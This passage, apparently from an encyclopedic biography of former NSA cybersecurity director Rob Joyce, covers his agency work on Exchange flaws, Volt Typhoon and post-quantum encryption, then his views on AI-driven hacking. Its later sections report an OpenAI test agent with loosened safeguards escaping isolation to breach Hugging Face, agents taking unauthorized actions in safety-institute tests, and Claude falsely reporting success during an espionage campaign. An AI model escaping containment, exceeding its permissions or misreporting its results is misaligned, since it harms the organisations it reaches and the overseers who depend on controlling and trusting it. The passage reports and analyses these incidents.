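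The NSA had found other flaws in Exchange Server and reported them to Microsoft, which patched four on April 13. An attacker could have used them to run code on a server remotely, according to CyberScoop's *NSA says it found new critical vulnerabilities in Microsoft Exchange Server*. The March patches did not protect against these flaws, CISA warned in *Apply Microsoft April 2021 Security Update to Mitigate Newly Disclosed Microsoft Exchange* (2021). Civilian agencies had two days to install the April patches.

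The case shows how the Vulnerabilities Equities Process can favour disclosure. The flaws could have been useful for spying, but national security systems, the Defense Department and its contractors also used Exchange, and Chinese hackers were already attacking it. Neuberger, by then at the White House, said some vulnerabilities pose "such a systemic risk that they require expedited disclosure". The public still does not know when the NSA found these flaws or whether it used them before reporting them.

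Joyce urged people to patch quickly. "Network defenders now have the knowledge needed to act, but so do adversaries," he said. Attackers can use a tool such as Ghidra to compare the old and new versions of a program and see what the patch changed. They can then write an exploit that works against anyone who has not installed the patch.

In December 2021 the NSA (2021) said it had reported five Exchange flaws that year. The fifth was probably one that Microsoft patched in October. Zero Day Initiative's *The October 2021 Security Update Review* (2021) credits it to the NSA and suggests that the agency had reported it along with the others, because its catalogue number is similar to theirs. It was less dangerous than the others because an attacker could not reach it from the internet.

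CBS News' *NSA alerts Microsoft to "series of critical vulnerabilities" in Microsoft Exchange email* called such disclosure a relatively new practice for the agency. Taking public credit was newer, and the NSA had done so for a serious Windows 10 flaw in January 2020. In 2022 the center reported dozens of zero-days, including a Windows flaw it disclosed jointly with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

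Joyce said in 2023 that the equities process defaulted "overwhelmingly" to defence, though he gave no figures for the flaws the government kept secret. He was more specific about companies that refused to fix a flaw because they no longer supported the product or considered the behaviour a feature. The NSA could not force them, and publishing the flaw would only help attackers, so the agency usually relied on pressure from other parts of the government.

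### Ukraine

More than a month before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, hackers took down several Ukrainian government websites and left a message telling visitors to expect the worst. Around the time of the invasion, attackers used at least seven new families of wipers, programs that destroy data. One attack disabled a satellite internet service that Ukraine's military used and cut off remote monitoring of wind turbines in Germany.

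The NSA, CISA and the FBI published warnings about Russian hackers in January, February and April. In the first four months of the year, the Collaboration Center and its partners exchanged information more than 2,000 times. The NSA sent more than 150 encryption devices to support operations during the crisis.

Joyce gave the Ukrainians much of the credit for withstanding the attacks. After years of Russian hacking, they kept good backups, so they could clean a wiped machine, reload it and carry on. They had also moved many systems from local data centres to Western cloud companies. Large security teams now defended a server instead of two administrators, and the NSA could share intelligence with those teams in a way it never could with the administrators.

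Joyce thought outsiders had underestimated Russia's cyber campaign, although the Russians had not combined it well with their conventional forces. By April 2023 Russian hackers were breaking into private security cameras, such as those in coffee shops, to watch aid convoys. In the United States they mostly spied on defence and transport companies, and he said they had not tried to disrupt the companies.

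### Encryption that resists quantum computers

The directorate's longest project concerned the threat that future quantum computers could pose to public-key encryption, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network. This encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve them. None exists yet, but an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them once one does, so waiting until then would be too late to protect long-lived secrets.

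In September 2022 the NSA published the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0, a list of quantum-resistant algorithms for national security systems. The agency aimed to finish the switch to these algorithms by 2033, and a presidential memorandum set 2035 as the latest date. Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post Quantum Cryptography* also lists 2027 as the year from which all new purchases must comply. The timetable is long because manufacturers have to redesign their products and the NSA has to approve them before agencies can buy them.

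Joyce compared the move to quantum-resistant encryption with the Y2K problem, when organizations had to find every program that stored years as two digits. He told them to start by listing where they used public-key encryption. Asked at CSIS about a supposed Chinese breakthrough, he said the claim had been wrong and he was still comfortable with the timetable. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that on December 2, 2026, the NSA urged owners and suppliers to move faster, days after Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards without breaking them in practice.

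### Volt Typhoon

On May 24, 2023, the NSA and its American and allied partners exposed a group of Chinese state hackers inside US critical infrastructure. Microsoft, which published its own findings the same day, called the group Volt Typhoon.

The hackers avoided notice by "living off the land", which means using the tools already on a network. They typically entered through an internet-facing device such as a firewall, obtained an administrator's login, and then used the same built-in Windows programs that administrators use. This left little or no malware for antivirus software to find. Application whitelisting did not help much either, because the programs were on the approved list. The group also sent its traffic through hacked routers in American homes and small offices, so its connections seemed to come from nearby.

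Joyce wrote in the NSA's 2023 review that the group left "no trace behind". That was an exaggeration, since the advisory listed commands that defenders could look for in their logs. But the real administrator may use the same commands every week, so defenders have to notice when an account is active at an odd hour or on a machine it has never used before. Once the group was inside, reading the logs this closely, as Joyce had advised at Enigma, was almost the only defence left.

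Officials concluded that the group was gaining hidden access in peacetime so that China could disrupt infrastructure in a conflict, a tactic known as pre-positioning. In May 2023 Microsoft had only moderate confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In February 2024 the NSA, CISA and the FBI said they had high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt physical services.

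Their main evidence was the choice of targets. Water, energy and transport companies hold few secrets that would interest a spy agency, but the country and its military depend on them. Some victims were on Guam, a US territory with large military bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan. The hackers' behaviour supported the same conclusion. They had kept access to some networks for at least five years, and they tried to move from office computers towards the systems that control equipment.

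China denied the accusation. The evidence is also hard to interpret, because the same access can be used for spying or sabotage, and nobody has publicly shown that Volt Typhoon switched anything off. The conclusion is about intent, and some of the intelligence behind it is probably secret. Preparation for sabotage is still the better explanation, since years of work inside a water utility would yield very little for a spy. Joyce returned to the threat from China in congressional testimony in 2025.

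### What he said about AI

Joyce began speaking publicly about AI while in office within months of ChatGPT's release. At CSIS in April 2023, he called the technology impressive but did not expect it to automate every attack within a year. He said nobody could yet give it a piece of software and have it find all the zero-days. He expected it to speed up hackers' existing work, above all by writing convincing English for deceptive emails and false identities, and to give hackers who used it an advantage over those who did not. His forecast was sound for the year it covered, though AI systems have since become able to find zero-days.

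Joyce thought an AI model that invents facts could not write intelligence for the president, but one that was right 90 percent of the time could help the NSA's overwhelmed analysts decide what to read first. He also expected China and others to try to steal American AI models, as they had stolen earlier technologies, but he would not discuss specific threats.

Later that month he spoke at the RSA conference in San Francisco, and Wired reported his advice on generative AI as "buckle up". He predicted examples of attackers using it successfully by the following year.

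On January 9, 2024, at a conference at Fordham University in New York, Joyce said that criminals and foreign intelligence services were already using the well-known AI models, and that their phishing messages were in better English as a result. He gave no examples, but Microsoft and OpenAI supported the general claim five weeks later, when they described state hackers using AI models for translation, research and drafting deceptive messages.

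He also said that AI and machine learning were helping the NSA find Chinese intrusions into critical infrastructure. His statement is the only evidence for this, but it makes sense. An intruder who uses a real employee's account and ordinary Windows tools still behaves differently from the employee, and machine learning is good at detecting unusual behaviour in large volumes of logs.

### The AI Security Center

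Nakasone announced the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center in September 2023. It brought together AI security work that had been scattered around the agency. The center was to promote the safe development and use of AI in national security systems and among defense contractors, and to create best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks for AI systems. It would also use signals intelligence to show companies how foreign adversaries used AI and how they attacked American AI systems.

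The new center was part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which was in Joyce's directorate. In his letter for the 2023 review, Joyce called it the agency's "new focal point" for this work and described AI as both a threat and an opportunity. Nakasone announced the center, but the documents do not show who proposed it or how much Joyce shaped its plans. The center published its first guidance, on deploying AI systems securely, in April 2024, after Joyce had left.

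The AI Security Center's current place in the NSA is unclear. *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'* (Otto, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the agency is creating five new organizations, including one for AI and another for cybersecurity, but does not say where the center would go.

### Retirement

On February 20, 2024, the NSA announced that Joyce would retire after 34 years, ExecutiveGov reported. Nakasone had handed over the agency earlier that month. Joyce gave up both his titles at the end of March. His deputy, David Luber, succeeded him as head of the directorate. Luber had been at the NSA for more than three decades and had earlier been executive director of US Cyber Command.

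## Adviser, congressional witness and speaker since 2024

Joyce left the NSA at the end of March 2024, and by late May he was advising OpenAI on security. He works through his company, Joyce Cyber LLC, which was publishing his posts by March 2025. The table combines his biographies from Joyce Cyber and the Aspen Security Forum, a national security conference. Neither biography gives starting dates, and the OpenAI date comes from OpenAI's announcement.

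| Company | Business | Joyce's role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI models | security adviser, by May 2024 |
| Microsoft | software and cloud services | adviser |
| PwC | accounting and consulting | adviser |
| DataTribe | builds and funds cybersecurity start-ups | venture partner |
| BlueVoyant | security monitoring | board member |
| Nokia of America | US arm of the Finnish network equipment maker | security director |
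| Nightwing | intelligence and cyber contracting | adviser |
| Corelight | network monitoring | adviser |
| Sandfly Security | intrusion detection for Linux | adviser |

World Wide Technology, a technology services company, has hosted Joyce on its podcast and on a conference panel, but neither biography lists a position there.

Several of these companies sell the kinds of products Joyce tells defenders to use. Corelight, for example, would benefit if more organizations monitored their networks as he recommends. But he gave much the same advice in his 2016 Enigma talk, when he was a government employee, so it did not come from these ties.

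### The OpenAI committee

Joyce is an outside adviser to OpenAI, not a member of its Safety and Security Committee. The Aspen Security Forum's biography makes him sound like a member by including "the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI" in his ongoing work. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on May 28, it named four board directors to lead it and five of its own experts as further members. It said it would also "retain and consult with" other specialists, including Joyce, "who advises OpenAI on security".

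The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's safeguards for 90 days and then make recommendations to the full board. That September, OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight body of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models. Together with the full board, it could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns.

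Paul Nakasone, Joyce's former boss at the NSA, had joined OpenAI's board in June and was one of the committee's four members. Joyce was not a member, so he had no vote on releases. There is no public account of what Joyce has advised or what OpenAI pays him.

### Testimony on China

On March 5, 2025, Joyce appeared before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In his written statement, *Testimony by Rob Joyce* (2025), he called Chinese hacking the most significant cybersecurity issue facing the United States and said that American defences were not keeping pace. Two days later, in *Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party Hearing 3/5/2025*, he said he had seen China's state hackers go from stealing intellectual property to preparing destructive attacks on infrastructure, as Volt Typhoon had done.

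He called for a campaign to penalize China in several ways at once, including with offensive cyber operations, as Friedman (2025) reported in *Former NSA cyber leader Joyce encourages policymakers to go further*. On a panel that July, Aspen Security Forum's *Cyber Intelligence* (2025), he said he wanted the United States to use cyber operations both to slow adversaries down and to take away their tools and servers. But he doubted that the threat of a destructive cyberattack would make China stop. China had put what he called "digital explosives" into American infrastructure, and the Chinese group Salt Typhoon had broken into telephone companies. These actions had angered the United States rather than frightened it, and he saw no reason to expect China to react differently. He therefore recommended adding sanctions, tariffs, prosecutions and the expulsion of diplomats.

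His argument is persuasive about peacetime but weaker about a war over Taiwan, the crisis China is thought to be preparing for, because nobody knows how an American president would act with the power and water supply at risk.

Joyce also warned the committee about home routers made by TP-Link, a company with Chinese roots. Martina reported in *US congressional panel urges Americans to ditch China-made routers* that the committee urged Americans to remove Chinese-made routers from their homes. Hacked routers had helped Volt Typhoon hide, but the Justice Department said in 2024 that most of the ones it had cleaned up were made by the American brands Cisco and Netgear and were vulnerable because their makers no longer updated them. Replacing old routers of any brand would therefore address that problem better than banning one manufacturer. Nokia also makes home routers, and it is unclear whether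 Joyce already had his post there when he testified.

### Staff cuts

Joyce's warning about the government's own staff drew the most attention at the hearing. The Trump administration had recently ordered agencies to dismiss probationary employees, who have usually been in their jobs for less than a year or two and are easier to fire. A judge found the order unlawful, and that week the administration revised its guidance to say it did not require the firings. By then CISA had let 130 people go, according to Breaking Defense's *Ex-NSA cyber chief warns of 'devastating impact' of potential DOGE-inspired firings*.

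Joyce said the NSA gave talented technical recruits intensive training and hands-on experience, and warned that firing probationary employees would "destroy a pipeline of top talent". Even people who kept their jobs were looking for safer ones to support their families. Laura Galante, a former senior intelligence official, agreed with him at the hearing, Nextgov reported in *Former intelligence officials denounce job cuts to federal cyber roles*. The NSA did not immediately say whether it had dismissed anyone.

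Almost a third of CISA's workforce had left by August 2025. On August 5, Joyce sat on a panel with Marci McCarthy, the agency's head of public affairs, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. DataTribe was one of the hosts. McCarthy said CISA was "going back to the basics" and concentrating on its core mission, and pointed to $100 million in new grants for state, local and tribal cybersecurity.

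In the exchange that Nextgov described in *Former and current officials clash over CISA's role in US cyber defenses*, Joyce replied, "I really think we've backslid." He said the government had lost not just senior managers but also technical experts and working relationships, and had too few of both before the cuts. He wanted it to rebuild that capacity first, and also to have "an intelligent conversation about regulation".

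Many of CISA's divisional and regional leaders were among those who left, so McCarthy's answer is weaker than it would be if most of the departing staff had worked outside the core mission. Grants can pay for equipment in a small town, but they don't replace the federal specialist who knew whom to call there. Joyce had little to gain commercially from this argument, since the companies he advises can hire the people the government loses.

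### From fake emails to finding flaws

Joyce changed his mind about AI and hacking in about a year. In The Cipher Brief's *Former NSA Director of Cybersecurity on Transformative Power of AI* (2024), an interview at a conference in Georgia, he said AI gave defenders the advantage because they have to find anomalies in huge amounts of data, a task computers do well. He still expected attackers to use AI for more convincing emails, but said it was "not capable of finding zero-day vulnerabilities". His advice was mostly about deepfakes. He said the systems that transmit audio and video should label anything AI has generated or altered.

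In November 2024, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

By the Aspen panel of July 2025, Joyce thought that offence had "a tremendous advantage". He reasoned that a model that writes working software has to be able to find errors in it, and that some errors are vulnerabilities. He said that one model, working only from written descriptions, had reproduced exploits for 87 percent of the flaws it was given. He also cited an AI that finished in the top 5 percent of a hacking contest against 400 human teams, and an AI agent called XBOW that led the rankings on HackerOne. Companies use HackerOne to invite hackers to test their security.

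The first figure probably comes from a 2024 experiment by Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois. GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 publicly known flaws when given their descriptions, but only one without them. That showed a danger to people who are slow to patch, but was little evidence that AI could find zero-days. XBOW was better evidence because it found new flaws in real companies' systems. Joyce acknowledged that these abilities were appearing before hackers had used them much in real operations. He also thought a defender with AI would beat an attacker without it.

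Later that year, at a Google summit in Washington, he questioned the idea that AI would find bugs and companies would fix them before criminals could use them. "Well, the problem with that theory is, we suck at patching," he said, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He thought Google could keep up with the patching, but saw a greater danger in old products that their makers no longer supported or that nobody was available to update.

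Joyce feared the equivalent of a "West Coast firestorm", in which attackers destroy much of the old, unsupported technology still in use before anyone replaces it. For example, a town's water pumps might run on a controller from a company that closed ten years ago. If an AI found a flaw in the controller in an afternoon, nobody would ever write a patch for it, so the town would have to isolate it or buy another. Google, by contrast, could patch a flaw in its own browser that week.

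He also warned companies about connecting AI agents to their email and internal documents. Intruders had begun to use a victim's own agents to search for the files most useful for extortion.

### Claude and Mythos

At the RSAC conference in San Francisco in March 2026, Joyce discussed Anthropic's report that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign. The hackers divided the attack into small steps and built a system of AI agents to carry them out, from mapping the target to removing the data. Joyce said the attack worked, according to Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026). He thought the AI's main strength was patience, because it could keep reading code long after a person would tire.

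Joyce was right that the method worked, but Anthropic's own report, published in November 2025, showed that it was not yet reliable. The hackers tried to break into about 30 organizations and succeeded at a few. People still made the main decisions, and Claude sometimes falsely reported success.

He told defenders to become very good at the basics, to use AI to spot unusual behaviour, and to run AI "red teams", which attack an organization's systems on its behalf. He argued that hackers would test the network anyway, so its owner should test it too and see the results. Security specialists Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, who were also at the conference and just as worried, told Otto (*Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, 2026) that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them.

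In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and gave a limited group of organizations early access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first. The Cloud Security Alliance and the SANS Institute issued a briefing on how to become "Mythos-ready". More than 50 people from the industry contributed, including Joyce, but it is not known which parts, if any, he wrote. In *Getting "Mythos Ready" with your Defenses*, Joyce (2026) recommended the briefing. He wrote that the time between finding a flaw and using it in an attack had fallen from weeks to hours, and that openly available models would have abilities similar to those of Mythos within months.

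The briefing told organizations to run AI agents on their own code, divide up their networks, keep an accurate list of their equipment and stop relying on old assumptions about how long they had to patch. Joyce suggested in his post that they use Claude Code, a product of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, for the first task.

He explained his reasoning in more detail on the AI Proving Ground Podcast episode *Mythos And The Disappearing Patch Window*. In one test, he said, an earlier Claude model produced a working Firefox exploit twice, while Mythos did so 178 times in several hundred attempts. The test started from known flaws, so it measured how well the models wrote exploits, not whether they could find zero-days. Mythos had found thousands of zero-days separately.

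Joyce did not consider AI a "universal skeleton key". As he had at the Enigma conference, he stressed that his NSA teams got to know a network better than its owners did. AI now gives many more attackers that knowledge, including knowledge of every default password and forgotten device. He recommended honeypots, which are decoy machines made to look valuable. Employees have no reason to open one, so any access is a strong sign of an intruder.

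Asked whether the government should control such models, he said it should work with the AI companies but "put some faith in" them, because they knew their models best. He noted that far more organizations could get OpenAI's cyber models than could get Mythos, but did not say which policy was better. The episode's notes disclose that he advises OpenAI. He did not mention the Hugging Face breach, so he probably recorded the conversation before the breach became public.

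### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into part of its network. The agent ran on OpenAI models, and OpenAI had been testing how well those models could find and exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI had loosened some of the usual safeguards and was running the test in an environment that should have been isolated. The agent got out and gained access to internal data and login credentials at Hugging Face.

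On August 5 Joyce discussed the breach at Black Hat with David Luber, his successor at the NSA, who had since retired. In Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026), Joyce compared the breach to the Morris Worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and disrupted thousands of computers. He said he had been wrong to expect language models to help hackers mainly with phishing and fake media.

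Joyce was talking about how the breach would change the way people think about their infrastructure. The comparison makes little sense in terms of damage, since WannaCry and NotPetya harmed far more people than one intrusion at one company, but it is closer in terms of influence. The Morris Worm was also an experiment that escaped its maker's control, and it led to lasting changes in how government and industry handled incidents. The breach was not entirely unusual. A day before the panel, Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that agents took unauthorized actions on the public internet in 10 of its 122 test runs.

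Joyce's most specific advice was to install patches for internet-facing devices immediately, without testing them. Customers normally test a patch for several days in case it crashes the network, but an attacker's AI can study the patch and produce an exploit the night it is released. Joyce would rather risk "a self-inflicted outage" than ransomware. That is reasonable for a firewall, which anyone on the internet can try to attack. In the reported remarks, he did not mention the risk that the update itself may be malicious, which is how NotPetya started.

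Neither Nextgov nor Jamison (2026), in *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations*, mentioned that Joyce advises OpenAI. Readers needed to know this because OpenAI's failure to contain its own test caused the breach. Joyce did not play the incident down, but all his reported advice was for organizations that might be attacked, and none was about how an AI company should run such tests. Nothing public connects him with the test. The breach also weakens his case for trusting the AI companies, since the company that knew these models best had failed to contain one.

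This appears to be his latest substantial public statement on AI. As of December 2, 2026, the newest entry on Joyce Cyber's blog was dated July 9.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Lennart Maschmeyer, a scholar of cyber conflict, argued in the journal *International Security* in 2026 that AI will favour defence. Joyce also expects that "long-term AI defense wins", after a dangerous period in which organizations still have old systems and have not yet put AI defences in place. On the podcast he rejected the saying that an attacker has to be right only once. Being right once gets the attacker past the first barrier, he said, but after that the defender has the "high ground" because the defender designed the network, knows what normal activity looks like and can set traps. Each further step gives the defender another chance to catch the intruder.

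So the disagreement is mainly about how long that period lasts and who gets through it safely. A bank with a large security team may already be better off with AI, but the town with the old pump controller is worse off, and more capable models will not help it until somebody pays for a new controller. Joyce's view that attackers have the advantage for now is convincing for the many organizations like the town.

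Other specialists think the alarm distracts from known fixes. The SANS Institute titled its account of a panel on the breach *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*. In September, Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, said AI had exposed long-standing problems in cybersecurity rather than creating new ones (Starks, 2026, *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*).

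Joyce says nearly the same. At Black Hat he described the AI tools as better at uncovering years of neglected problems, rather than inventing new kinds of attack. He differs over speed. Segmentation and multifactor login still work, but a month-long patching routine does not, and even instant patching cannot stop an attacker who has a zero-day. There may not be much time to adjust. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) quotes Rob T. Lee, who was on the SANS panel, as saying that removing the safeguards from an open-source model was "trivial". Experts told Axios that such models would be able to repeat the Hugging Face breach within months.
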